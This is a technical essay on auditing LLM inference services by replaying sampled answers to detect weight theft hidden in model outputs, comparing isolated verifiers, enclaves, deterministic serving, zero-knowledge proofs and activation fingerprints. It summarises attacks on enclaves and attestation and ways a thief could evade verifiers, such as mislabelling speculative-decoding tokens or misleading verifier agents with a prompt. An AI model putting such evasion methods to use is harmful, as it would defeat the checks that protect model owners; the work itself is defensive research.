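The simplest form of isolation that Rinberg and colleagues describe uses access controls and containers. A container gives a program its own files and network settings, but shares the core of the operating system with other programs on the machine. This approach is cheap and adds little work. It can stop accidents, as well as intruders who have only an ordinary account on the serving system, but anyone who takes over the shared operating system controls every container on it.

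*GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack that gains control of a GPU and then of the host's CPU. It uses Rowhammer, in which repeated memory accesses change neighbouring bits. Earlier Rowhammer attacks on GPUs could only corrupt programs running on the GPU. The researchers carried out the full attack on only one GPU, though they tested the later steps on others using simulated errors. An intruder on an inference server probably already runs code on its GPU, so the verifier should be on a different machine.

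### Separate machines and staff

A company can spend more to run a second inference stack in parallel, just for verification. This stops an intruder who escapes from a container, because there is nothing else on the machine to reach. If the second stack also has its own logins, build system and administrators, it can withstand a stolen account or a dishonest employee on the serving team.

Some people usually still have power over both teams. Someone who can appoint administrators for both systems could give themselves access to each, and a flaw in a product that both teams bought would affect both systems. The separation also makes ordinary work harder, because the teams have to coordinate every model release and the verification team needs enough expertise to run the model without help from the people it is checking.

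### Several independent verifiers

Rinberg and colleagues would let a company that runs several verifiers use independent teams of AI agents as well as engineers. But if the agents all use the same model, a prompt that misleads one may mislead them all.

Suppose an intruder has an independent 10% chance of taking over each of three verifiers. If one flag is enough to start an investigation, the intruder has to control all three, and the chance of that is 0.1%. If the company acts only when a majority agrees, controlling two is enough, and the chance rises to 2.8%. Alves and colleagues use a stricter rule in EigenAI, where an answer stands only if at least two thirds of the verifiers confirm it.

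However, each verifier holds a full copy of the weights, so adding verifiers gives an intruder more chances to steal them. In the same example, the chance that the intruder gets into at least one verifier is 27%, compared with 10% for a single verifier. The extra verifiers make the alarm harder to silence, but they are worthwhile only if the company tightly limits what each one can send.

The verifiers also need to check some of the same records. If each record went to only one of three verifiers, an intruder who controlled one could hide a third of the evidence. If two verifiers' scores for the same record differ by more than the usual noise, at least one verifier has a problem.

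### Trusted execution environments

Whoever administers a computer can normally read its memory and change its programs. An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is designed to prevent this. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) say the processor should encrypt the enclave's memory with keys that the host's operating system never has, and should detect tampering with that memory.

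Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, breaks remote attestation, the process behind Tinfoil's signed reports, into these steps:

1. The hardware records a measurement, usually a hash, of the enclave's software, along with the machine's security version.
2. It signs this report with an attestation key, which it derives from a secret held in the machine.
3. The chip maker's certificates show that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
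4. The person or program relying on the enclave checks the signature and certificates, and compares the measurement with the expected one.

A company can encrypt the weights and the logs and release the decryption keys only to a verifier that passes this check. EigenAI splits its key among several servers, each of which checks the attestation before releasing its share. An intruder who controls fewer than a set number of these servers learns nothing useful about the key.

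Most large models run on GPUs, so the protection has to extend to them. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 encrypts data travelling between the CPU and the GPU, but not the GPU's own memory or its direct links to other GPUs. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. The GPU's configuration also has to be verified. In the system described by *PAL*M* (2026), the CPU's enclave does this by obtaining an attestation from the GPU.

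Asad and Grunseid ran models in this mode on Blackwell chips and found that well-configured inference was only about 1% to 3% slower. They measured performance and assumed the mode was secure. The mode also makes faults harder to investigate, because Nvidia's profiling tool disables its GPU tracing to avoid leaking protected data.

An enclave is meant to stop an intruder with administrator access from reading the weights or changing the replay, but it cannot stop them from turning the machine off. *PAL*M* excludes such attacks from its threat model, so a company should treat a missing verdict as a possible attack.

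Attestation doesn't find programming errors either. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's enclave technology, explains that attestation proves what code the machine loaded, "not that the code is correct". A verifier with a flaw in the program that reads its records would still pass attestation, and an intruder could exploit the flaw.

### Known attacks on enclaves

In 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. Sakurai attributes both largely to the processor encrypting the same data at the same address in the same way each time. On Intel's enclaves, an attacker with such a device can extract the attestation key and forge reports. Intel (2025) said TEE.fail did not change its position that its protection does not cover physical attacks of this kind.

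A newer device drops some writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used it to forge attestation reports on Intel's TDX enclaves. Their result contradicts Asad and Grunseid's statement that the hardware detects replayed memory. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the device costs under $200, the attacker also needs software control of the server, and a simple software patch is not feasible.

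These attacks threaten a company less if it keeps its verifier in its own guarded building than if it rents a machine elsewhere. But the DDRop device takes only minutes to install, so a bribed technician could install it. The company should not let anyone work on the machine alone.

Attacks that need only software are more worrying here, because an intruder may be able to carry them out remotely. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports one that ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April 2026. A malicious host that controls the start-up firmware can read and change an AMD enclave's memory and forge its attestation. AMD has issued firmware updates. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used another software attack to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of an older AMD chip, EPYC Milan. Someone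 with that secret could presumably make a vulnerable machine look fully updated.

An attacker may also divert a client's connection away from the enclave instead of attacking the enclave itself. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a network connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine. The client had checked which software was running but not where the server was. A company that released its keys over such a connection could be sending them to the attacker.

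As a remedy, Sakurai proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it owns and accept attestations only from those processors. In tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. It also rejects reports forged with a key stolen from someone else's machine, because the chip maker's certificate ties each key to one processor. It does not help if the attacker has tampered with one of the organisation's own machines.

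An enclave is therefore a useful addition to a separate, guarded machine, but a poor replacement for one.

### Checking without GPUs

If the verifier runs on ordinary CPUs, the company doesn't have to trust a GPU's driver, firmware or attestation. A large server can also hold a 1 TB model in its main memory, so the verifier doesn't need protected links between GPUs.

CPU-only checking would stop an attack like GPUBreach from reaching the verifier. But the attacks in the previous section all target CPU enclaves or connections to them, so removing the GPU would not prevent those.

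Checking answers on a CPU server is slower and, because different chips round differently, less precise. Alves and colleagues say that the CPU environments they considered for repeatable inference are 10 to 100 times slower than GPUs. If a CPU server took a minute per answer, a company that checks 50,000 answers a day would need 35 servers, each with its own copy of the weights. The company could instead check fewer answers, or use the CPU verifier only to recheck some of another verifier's work.

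### An air gap with timed transfers

The strongest isolation Rinberg and colleagues describe is an air gap, or at least a connection that opens only at set times. An intruder on the serving machines could no longer control the verifier remotely or watch what it does, and anyone who broke into the verifier would have no open network over which to send out the weights.

Data still has to enter the air-gapped server, and it could contain an attack. The records should therefore have a simple fixed format, such as a list of token numbers and settings, so the verifier can reject anything else. Software updates are more dangerous because they contain code that the verifier will run. The air gap also does not stop a dishonest employee who can enter the room.

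If staff carry the records in on a drive, that drive should never leave, because a drive big enough for a day's records may also be big enough to carry out the weights, whole or in parts. Suppose the company transfers a random 1% of its 500 million daily records, at 4 KB each for the prompt and answer. That is 20 GB a day, and a reused drive of that size could remove the compressed 62.5 GB model in four trips. To get the verdicts out, staff could read them from a screen and type them into another system.

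The transfers also delay the alarm, and a daily transfer could come too late in the worst case calculated earlier. A company could use a connected verifier for quick checks and an air-gapped one to recheck some of the same records. The air-gapped verifier might not stop a fast theft, but it could reveal tampering with the connected one.

### A second copy of the weights and of customers' text

Verification requires the company to store the weights in at least one more place. A copy on a verifier is harder to steal over the network than one on an inference server, because the verifier needs to send so little data. Someone could still steal the storage device, since 1 TB fits easily on one drive. Encrypting the drive protects the weights as long as the key is not stored on the same machine. For private models, Tinfoil encrypts the disk and gives the key only to an enclave that has passed attestation.

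The verifier also reads customers' conversations, which may contain medical details or business secrets. Checking 50,000 answers a day for a year copies more than 18 million answers to a second location. The verifier does not need customers' names, and it can delete each record after scoring it if the main log keeps the original. Encrypting the stored records, as EigenAI does, protects conversations from the people who run the storage, but the company still has to decide who may read a flagged answer.

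If the company has promised some customers that it will not keep their conversations, it could check the model's answers to them immediately and then delete them, but it could not replay those answers after an alarm. It could instead leave these customers out of the audit, but a thief's accomplice would then sign up on the same terms to avoid being checked.

### The reference build

A replay cannot reveal tampering that affects both systems in the same way. The company therefore needs a reference build, meaning a set of weights, code and settings that it has good reason to believe is clean.

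A model ledger can confirm that the weights are the ones the company released. For the code, two teams can each build the program from reviewed source and compare the results. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces exactly the same file. Tinfoil does something similar with public models, where anyone can repackage a given version and check that they get the same root hash. A trusted build also provides the expected measurement for attestation. Without a trusted build, the company would know which software was running but not whether it was safe.

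If maintaining a separate stack costs too much, the company can use code from before the break-in, as Rinberg and colleagues suggest, but it may be hard to establish when the break-in happened. If someone breaks in during March and staff discover it in June, they can't rely on a version from May, but they may not learn until much later that the break-in happened in March.

This fallback applies only to the code. The verifier still needs the model that produced the answers. Old code may be unable to run a new model, and it may contain security flaws that the company has since fixed. It may also round numbers differently, so the company would have to calibrate the verifier again.

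Keeping several dated versions offline would let investigators replay the same suspicious records with each version that supports the model. If the scores change sharply between, say, the April and May versions, investigators would have good reason to check the code changes made in between for tampering, though an ordinary bug could also cause the difference.

### Independence or matching

Accuracy favours a verifier that matches the serving machines, while independence favours one that differs from them. These aims conflict in only some parts of the system:

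| Part | Same or different? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, tokenizer, prompt template, sampler and settings | Same | A difference changes which token the replay should choose. |
| Chips, drivers and inference software | Same for accuracy, different for independence | A difference adds noise, but shared parts can have shared flaws. |
| Logins, build machines, network, building and staff | Different | They do not affect the calculation. |

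A company can therefore gain much of the independence without making the check less accurate. It can use the same type of GPU as the serving machines while keeping the administrators, build system and network separate. A flaw in the shared GPU driver would still be a risk, but an intruder would first need a way to reach it, and the verifier accepts only simple records.

The verifier's own program may be short, but if it needs the same inference software as the serving machines to reproduce their rounding, it also depends on that much larger program, which reduces the benefit of simple code. The company can remove features the verifier does not use, such as streaming, as long as this does not change the calculation.

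EigenAI prioritizes matching hardware and relies on many verifiers with different owners for independence. This protects against a dishonest operator, but a flaw in the shared GPU type could affect every verifier.

Another solution is to use two verifiers. One matches the serving machines and checks most of the sample with a strict threshold. The other uses chips from a different maker and separately written software, and rechecks a small share with a threshold that allows for the extra noise. If an intruder corrupts the matching verifier, the other can still detect large changes to the answers, but it would miss small ones, especially on models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is sensitive to a change of software. Simulating the serving GPU's rounding on other chips, as *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* proposes, could eventually remove this weakness.

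The second verifier is probably unnecessary against a criminal group that relies on stolen passwords, because separate logins already block that attack. It makes more sense against a state that might know of an undisclosed flaw in a widely used GPU driver, or have planted one. Such an attacker might get into every verifier that uses the driver, but would need a different flaw to get into the one with different chips and software.

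## What verification costs, and how other methods compare

Among the researchers who designed the check, Rinberg and colleagues write that a separate verification server does not constrain inference throughput, and Karvonen and colleagues claim zero overhead for the provider and no changes to standard inference software. These claims are nearly true for ordinary decoding, because the check uses text that the servers have to produce anyway. But the provider still has to keep records, control the seeds and use a sampler it can reproduce, and it may have to change one of the most common ways of speeding up a model.

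### Records, seeds and samplers

The earlier service sends 500 million answers a day. If each prompt and each answer has about 500 tokens, or 2 KB, the inference log grows by 2 TB a day, or 730 TB a year. This averages 23 MB a second, which is little for a data centre. Methods that record more than text need much more space. *IMMACULATE* calls its 1 KB per token negligible because the provider can soon delete it, but on this service it would come to 250 TB a day.

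The API server has to write each record before it sends the answer. This delays the answer slightly but does not slow the GPUs. If the service sends its text in blocks and each write takes 5 milliseconds, every block arrives 5 milliseconds late. The delays do not add up, because the model generates the next block during the write.

Using seeds adds a little computation. vLLM accepts a seed for each request as a standard setting, but it then has to run a separate random generator for each request instead of drawing numbers for the whole batch at once. Secure random numbers add more work, because the Gumbel-max trick needs one random number per vocabulary entry for each token. A server that writes 1,000 tokens a second with 100,277 entries therefore needs about 100 million numbers a second. The server could hash once per token to get a short key and expand that key with a fast cipher, which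 would be less wasteful than hashing separately for each number. Rinberg and colleagues expect little overhead, which is plausible with a design like this.

Karvonen and colleagues put the sampler's core logic at a few dozen lines, so copying it to the verifier is easy. Keeping the two copies identical is harder, because every change to the production sampler has to reach the verifier at the same time. Many services also offer constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break a required format, such as a table or code. The verifier then has to block the same tokens at the same positions, which Karvonen and colleagues did not test.

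### Speculative decoding

The largest burden that verification could place on the serving side is the loss of speculative decoding. Karvonen and colleagues say that this technique often makes inference 2 to 3 times as fast, while Rinberg and colleagues say 1.5 to 2.5 times. A company that switched it off to make auditing easier would therefore generate answers at 33% to 67% of its former speed, although a busy server that already keeps its chips fully used would probably lose less.

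The method works because a model can check several tokens in about the time it takes to write one. The large model runs the draft model's next few tokens through one parallel pass, much like prefill. In a common version, the large model accepts each draft token with probability

min(1, q / p)

where q is the large model's probability for the token and p is the draft model's. If it rejects a token, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft model underrated, in proportion to q − p. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one extra token of its own.

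Suppose the large model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%, while the draft model gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. If the draft model proposes A, the large model always accepts it. It accepts B with probability 24.5 / 40, or 61.25%, and C with probability 9 / 10, or 90%. When it rejects a token, the replacement is always A, because only A has a higher probability under the large model than under the draft model. The final probability of A is therefore 50% + 40% × 38.75% + 10% × 10%, or 66.5%, the same as under the large model alone.

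Speculative decoding keeps the token probabilities the same but changes which token a given seed selects. An ordinary replay would therefore find many mismatches in honest answers, much as it does with the wrong seed. To reproduce the choices, the verifier also has to run the draft model and needs the random numbers used to propose, accept and replace tokens. Numerical noise can change the result of each step, so near-ties become more common.

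The check that Karvonen and colleagues sketched relies on the inference server to label each token as an accepted draft, a replacement or an extra. An intruder could choose among up to three tokens at a position and label the chosen token to match. Each choice could leak up to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, which is about 20 times the headline leak rate of 0.08 bits per token. The verifier could avoid this by computing the labels itself, since it has both models, the seed and the served text. For this to work, the company would have to fix the length of each draft or have a trusted machine log it.

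A simpler solution is to accept a draft token only if the large model, using the logged seed, would have chosen the same one. The text is then the same as in ordinary decoding, apart from numerical noise, and the verifier can ignore the draft model. The speed depends on how often the two models agree. In the toy example, they agree 82.5% of the time if both use the same random offsets, compared with 44% if they choose independently. The ordinary rule accepts 83.5% of drafts, so the company might keep nearly all the extra speed without changing the replay. This calculation covers only three tokens, and neither paper tested the arrangement on a real model.

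### What one check costs

Prefill is 3 to 10 times as fast as decode, a range that Rinberg and colleagues narrow to 3 to 5 times for short texts. A check's speed advantage over serving the request is smaller, because the inference server also runs the prompt through prefill. With a 500-token prompt, a 500-token answer and prefill 5 times as fast as decode, serving takes as long as decoding 600 tokens (500 / 5 + 500). The check takes as long as decoding 200 tokens (1,000 / 5), a third of the serving time. For the same request, serving takes twice as long as the check if prefill is 3 times as fast as decode, and 5.5 times as long if it is 10 times as fast.

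Checking only a small sample of answers saves far more than this. Checking 50,000 answers a day, or one in 10,000, means processing 50 million tokens. Karvonen and colleagues put the price of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens. At $3, the daily bill would be $150, and prefill should cost less. Salaries for the people who run a second isolated system and investigate its alarms would cost much more.

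### One GPU for every 200,000

Rinberg's team estimates that one verification GPU for every 200,000 serving GPUs is enough to detect a theft with 99.9999% confidence. Readers can check this estimate using the paper's traffic figures of 1 TB a day and 2 KB per answer.

If the verification GPU worked only as fast as a serving GPU, it would check one answer in 200,000, or 2,500 of the 500 million answers a day. At 3 to 10 times that speed, it checks 7,500 to 25,000 a day. In their main calculation of sampling rates, Rinberg and colleagues require the company to draw at least 1,000 tampered answers. If the thief tampers with 1% of answers, the company draws 75 to 250 tampered answers a day and reaches 1,000 in 4 to 13 days on average. To be 99.9999% confident of drawing at least 1,000, it has to check about 116,000 answers, which takes 5 to 15 days, or 8 to 23 days if the speed advantage is only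 2 to 5.5 times because serving includes prefill of the prompt.

So the estimate holds if the company can wait a week or two, which is often acceptable. A thief who hides 1.5 bits in each token of 1% of the answers would need about 133 days to steal a 1 TB model, even after compressing it 16-fold. The company could also act on much less evidence. Checking the 460 answers needed to draw one tampered answer would take 30 to 90 minutes, and checking the 12,460 needed to draw 100 would take 12 to 40 hours.

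The estimate is less convincing if the company wants to monitor each chip separately. In the earlier example of 10,000 chips, each chip would get only 0.75 to 2.5 checks a day, so collecting 14 checks on one chip would take 6 to 19 days. The confidence figure also includes only the chance of sampling a tampered answer, not the chance of recognising it as tampered.

For a real service, the ratio matters less than the size of the smallest machine that can run the model. Suppose a serving GPU produces 1,000 answer tokens a second, counting everything it does. The service then needs about 2,900 GPUs, and under the estimate the verifier would get about 20 minutes of one GPU's time a day. But a 1 TB model does not fit on one GPU. Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB of memory, so the verifier needs at least eight of them. If each handles 4,000 tokens a second in prefill, the eight could check about 2.8 million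 answers a day, or more than one in 200. They would make up about 0.3% of the fleet, which is far more than one in 200,000 but still a small share, and the company could check many more answers with them.

### When the prompt is long

These figures assume short prompts, but many requests now include a whole book, a large codebase or the history of a long task. Inference servers usually keep the key-value cache from earlier requests, so when a customer asks another question about the same material, the server processes only the new text. An isolated verifier does not have that cache and has to process the entire prompt.

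The table compares the work on each side when prefill is 10 times as fast as decode. One unit is the work of decoding one token.

| Prompt and answer | Serving | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens, then 500 | 550 | 100 |
| 100,000 tokens, then 500, no cache | 10,500 | 10,050 |
| 100,000 tokens, then 500, cache on the server only | 500 | 10,050 |
| 100,000 tokens, then 500, cache on both sides | 500 | 50 |

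When only the server has a cache, the check takes 20 times as much compute time as serving the answer, or 67 times as much if prefill is only 3 times as fast as decode. Rinberg and colleagues note that the advantage of prefill grows with longer texts, because decode has to reread a larger cache for every token. But prefill would have to be 201 times as fast as decode (100,500 / 500) for the check to take no more compute time than serving the answer.

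The company can handle even this load if it checks one answer in 10,000. If all 50,000 sampled answers had such prompts, the verifier would process about 5 billion tokens a day, enough to keep 15 GPUs busy at 4,000 tokens a second each, out of a fleet of thousands. But the estimate of one GPU in 200,000 would be too low by a factor of about 100.

The company can reduce this computation by sampling whole conversations, because one prefill can check every answer in the text. If a software agent writes 100 answers of 500 tokens each after an opening text of 100,000 tokens, the verifier can check them all by processing 150,000 tokens, or 1,500 per answer. The company should also store shared text once in the log and refer to it by its hash, because the 100 records would take up more than 40 MB if each repeated the opening text.

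Copying the cache from the inference server would be a mistake, because an intruder could have altered it and because it is large (about 33 GB for 100,000 tokens with Llama 3.1 70B). The verifier could safely reuse a cache it built itself, for example for a long set of instructions that opens every conversation.

Caching also affects accuracy. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the point where prefill ends and decode begins changes how a server groups its additions. A verifier that processes the whole text in one pass may therefore round differently from a server that built the text up over many requests, so long conversations could produce more benign mismatches than the short prompts used in published tests.

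### Deterministic serving and re-execution

Deterministic serving removes these mismatches, but it adds overhead to every answer, not just the sampled ones. In 2025, Rinberg's team put this overhead at about 60%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, another open-source serving program, later reduced it to about 34%.

Tests in 2026 found larger slowdowns. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server handling 11 requests, only one of which had to be repeatable. The software moved the whole batch to slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) reports that throughput fell by up to 74% for a whole service and that matrix multiplication alone ran up to 36 times slower. A company that lost 74% of its throughput would need 3.8 times as many GPUs to handle the same load.

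LLM-42 reduces the overhead by generating text with the fast kernels, checking it with repeatable ones and redoing the parts that differ. The overhead then depends on how many requests need repeatable answers. This suits a customer who wants to repeat one experiment, but it gives little protection against weight theft, because a thief would hide data in the answers that don't need to be repeatable.

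CoRun and *BlockLock* (2026) instead keep the batch shape fixed, which lets them mostly use the standard fast kernels. CoRun does this by padding the batch. However, a verifier that runs prefill has a different batch shape from a server that decodes, so it might have to regenerate the answer token by token to get an exact match. This takes little compute on a small sample. One GPU can decode 50,000 answers of 500 tokens each in less than eight hours.

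Xin and colleagues found that many fast kernels already give the same result regardless of the batch. Differences between batches come from the serving software, which uses the batch size to decide which kernel to run and how to divide the work. Existing deterministic modes avoid this by always running one conservative kernel for each operation. Detent instead finds the few values in the selection program through which the batch affects these choices, and fixes only those. For attention in Llama 3.1 70B, the program computes 8,076 values, and only 3 of its 26 final settings depend on the batch.

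On four H100 chips, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as the standard software, depending on the model and workload. SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. These figures compare time per token, so they are not directly comparable with the throughput losses above.

Detent's seeded answers also matched bit for bit when the software processed the finished text in one pass, which is what a verification server does. If other groups confirm this, a company could require exact matches while slowing its service by 4% to 17%. The verifier would need the same kernels, the same fixed values and probably the same type of chip. The results come from a November 2026 preprint by the system's own developers, who tuned the values for each kind of traffic. Values tuned for the wrong kind of traffic could make the service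 up to 4.17 times as slow.

A company may also want repeatable inference for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and a training program then recomputes their probabilities. With standard software, Xin and colleagues found that the recomputed probabilities exactly matched the originals on only 1.0% to 47.7% of tokens. One training run collapsed with standard software but stayed stable with Detent. An AI company that adopts deterministic kernels for training could reuse them for auditing.

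EigenAI, the commercial service described earlier, combines deterministic serving with re-execution. Alves and colleagues ran a set of 1,000 prompts on two H100 machines, and the results of all 10,000 runs matched exactly. None matched between an A100 and an H100. During testing, they traced some differences to faulty memory and fixed them by turning on error correction.

They report that their deterministic kernels reach 95% to 98% of the speed of Nvidia's standard library. This compares individual matrix operations and not whole services, so it doesn't contradict the much larger losses in LLM-42 and CoRun. EigenAI saves money on checking by re-running an answer only if someone disputes it or requests a spot check. An operator caught cheating loses a deposit. If cheating would gain the operator G, the deposit is S and the chance of a challenge is π, the expected gain is:

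(1 − π)G − πS

Cheating loses money on average when the probability of a challenge, π, is greater than G / (G + S), where G is the gain from cheating and S is the deposit. If the gain is $1,000 and the deposit is $1 million, challenging one answer in 1,000 is enough. But if the gain is a model worth $1 billion and the deposit is $10 million, π would have to be above 99%. The deposit can therefore discourage an operator from substituting a cheaper model, but not from stealing a valuable one. It also doesn't deter outside intruders, who have no deposit to lose.

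### Zero-knowledge proofs

Unlike replay, a zero-knowledge proof does not require the checker to have the model. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, then produces a mathematical proof that the committed model gave a particular answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the calculation. An inline gate that checked proofs would not need its own copy of the weights, which would leave one fewer copy to protect.

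Making the proof is slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that needed 986 seconds to prepare commitments and 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about 41 days. ZKTorch, a 2025 system, took 2,646 seconds per token on a model with 7 billion parameters. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) puts the overhead of such systems at thousands of times that of ordinary inference, and proposes recording intermediate results so that a checker can re-run separate blocks of the calculation.

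Newer systems are much faster. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves whole answers at 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, and a verifier can check the proof in 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raises the rate to 1,855 tokens a minute. At 86 tokens a minute, a 500-token answer takes almost six minutes to prove, which is too slow for a waiting customer but could work for an audit. However, GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and the largest commercial models would take far longer.

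According to Song (2026) in *FlashProve-Next*, FlashProve, which Song considers the most efficient system, takes about 71 to 93 times as long as prefill. A replay is a single prefill, so roughly the same ratio holds between a proof and a replay.

Song also points out that such systems usually prove a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, while the real service uses floating-point numbers. The two can choose different tokens at near-ties or in long answers, and then an honest provider has no valid proof to offer. Song's own system lets the service run normally, records its intermediate results, and later proves a random sample of the calculations. If a fraction σ of the work is bad and the proof covers k samples, the chance of catching it is:

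1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

If half the work is bad, checking 10 samples detects the problem 99.9% of the time. The default settings use 315 samples, because a dishonest provider can make many attempts and publish only the one that passes. Generating one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, and checking it took about 10 milliseconds.

This would catch a provider that switched to a cheaper model, but not a thief who hides data in the answers. By default, the system tolerates changes to just under half of the tokens in every answer. Using 2,073 samples can lower that limit to one in ten, but proving then takes 6.6 times as much work. A thief could hide weights by changing far fewer tokens, and Song explicitly excludes small-scale token tampering.

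Outsiders can sometimes avoid computationally heavy proofs if the weights are public. In *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026) split a customer's request between two servers so that neither learns its contents, and the customer can verify the result. The servers do no work beyond ordinary inference, and for Llama 2 70B the customer stores 179 MB instead of 140 GB. The customer's privacy depends on the two servers not colluding, and the method does not suit a company that keeps its weights secret.

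### Enclaves for the whole service

A company could run every inference server in an enclave instead of checking answers later. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 1% to 3%. On a fleet of 2,900 GPUs, that equals the work of 29 to 87 GPUs, more than the eight the verifier uses.

If an enclave works, it can prevent a theft that a replay would only detect. But attestation does not reveal flaws in the serving software, and such flaws are more likely in a large serving program that changes often than in a short verification program.

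Song adds that enclaves tie a company to particular chips and do not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. A company that serves its model on several kinds of chip could therefore protect only part of its fleet this way. Replay works with any chip, though different chips add noise.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

Another family of methods compares activations, the intermediate results that pass between the model's layers, instead of tokens. As the server processes each token, it saves a short fingerprint of its activations. The verifier runs the same text through prefill and compares its own fingerprints with the saved ones.

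One such method, TOPLOC, saves the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last layer. Karvonen and colleagues propose Activation-DiFR, which multiplies all the activations by a random matrix to reduce thousands of numbers to a few. This roughly preserves distances, so two sets of activations that were close remain close.

Fingerprints reveal a faulty model after very few tokens, because every token gives evidence even if the server chose it correctly. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly with 2 tokens, while comparing tokens took several hundred. The fingerprints are also small. To detect an 8-bit cache on the same model with an AUC of at least 0.999, Activation-DiFR needed 0.28 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 0.56 when both sides used the same chips. When the server used an A100 and the verifier an H200, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25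 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32.

Neither method can verify that the server sampled its tokens correctly, because the fingerprints will match for any text run through the right model. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, the strict AUC for detecting a wrong seed was 0.51 even with 16 tokens, about the same as guessing.

This weakness matters little if the concern is a provider trying to save money, because the provider would have to run the full model anyway to produce the fingerprints. But a weight thief has no reason to avoid running the full model, and the inference server already does so, which means it produces matching fingerprints after each altered token. Song groups a third method, SVIP, with these two and notes that all three require the verifier to have the weights and the full text.

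Fingerprints could help a thief if the company sent them to customers. Each one has room for 58 bits (7.25 bytes) per token, hundreds of times the headline leak rate, and a thief could hide data in the small errors that the verifier has to tolerate. The company should send fingerprints only to its own log.

### Tests from the outside

Customers of a closed service can usually see only its answers. They have reason to check those answers, because quality can differ even between companies offering the same open model. Karvonen and colleagues cite an evaluation of services offering the model Kimi K2, in which some were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version in how they used software tools.

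Black-box tests compare many answers from the service with many from a trusted copy of the model. One test measures the difference between the two sets of answers, character by character or token by token. Another, the rank-based uniformity test, takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from the trusted copy for each prompt. It then ranks the service's answer among the trusted copy's answers by the probability the trusted model assigns to each. If the service is running the same model, every rank should be equally common across prompts.

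The service does not have to cooperate or spend anything, but the customer has to generate 100 answers, whereas a replay needs one prefill. If decode takes 3 to 10 times as long per token, each check takes roughly 300 to 1,000 times as much compute time for short prompts. The tests are also less sensitive. Karvonen and colleagues report that the rank test could not reliably distinguish an 8-bit model from the original, while comparing seeded tokens could distinguish them within a few thousand tokens.

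These tests are close to useless against hidden data, because good steganography leaves the distribution of the text almost unchanged.

### What each method would cost the same service

The table applies these figures to the service with 2,900 GPUs and 500 million answers a day. The calculations use 1,000 tokens a second for serving, 4,000 for prefill, and 50,000 sampled answers a day for methods that use sampling. The estimates for proofs depend on FlashProve's ratio holding for a large model.

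| Method | Who pays, and how much | What a pass shows | Does it catch hidden weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of a sample | The auditor: 0.15 GPUs of work, but at least 8 to hold the model | The served tokens fit the model and the seed, within noise | Yes, above the noise |
| Deterministic serving with replay | The serving side: about 120 to 490 GPUs at Detent's slowdown, plus the auditor's 8 | The served tokens match exactly | Yes, any changed token in a checked answer |
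| Enclaves for all serving | The serving side: 29 to 87 GPUs | The expected software started | It may prevent the theft, but does not check the answers |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The serving side: 10 to 13 GPUs for the sample, or over 100,000 for every answer | The committed model produced the answer, without revealing the weights | Only if the proof covers the sampling of every token |
| Activation fingerprints | Both: 0.1 to 7.5 TB of extra records a day, plus the replay | The text and the activations are consistent | No |
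| Black-box tests | The customer: about 29 GPUs | The answers look typical of the model | No |

A company can combine replay with fingerprints for little more compute than replay alone, because one prefill produces both the logits and the activations. The fingerprints would reveal a quantized model or a faulty chip within a few tokens, and the seeded comparison would show whether the server sent the tokens it should have sampled.
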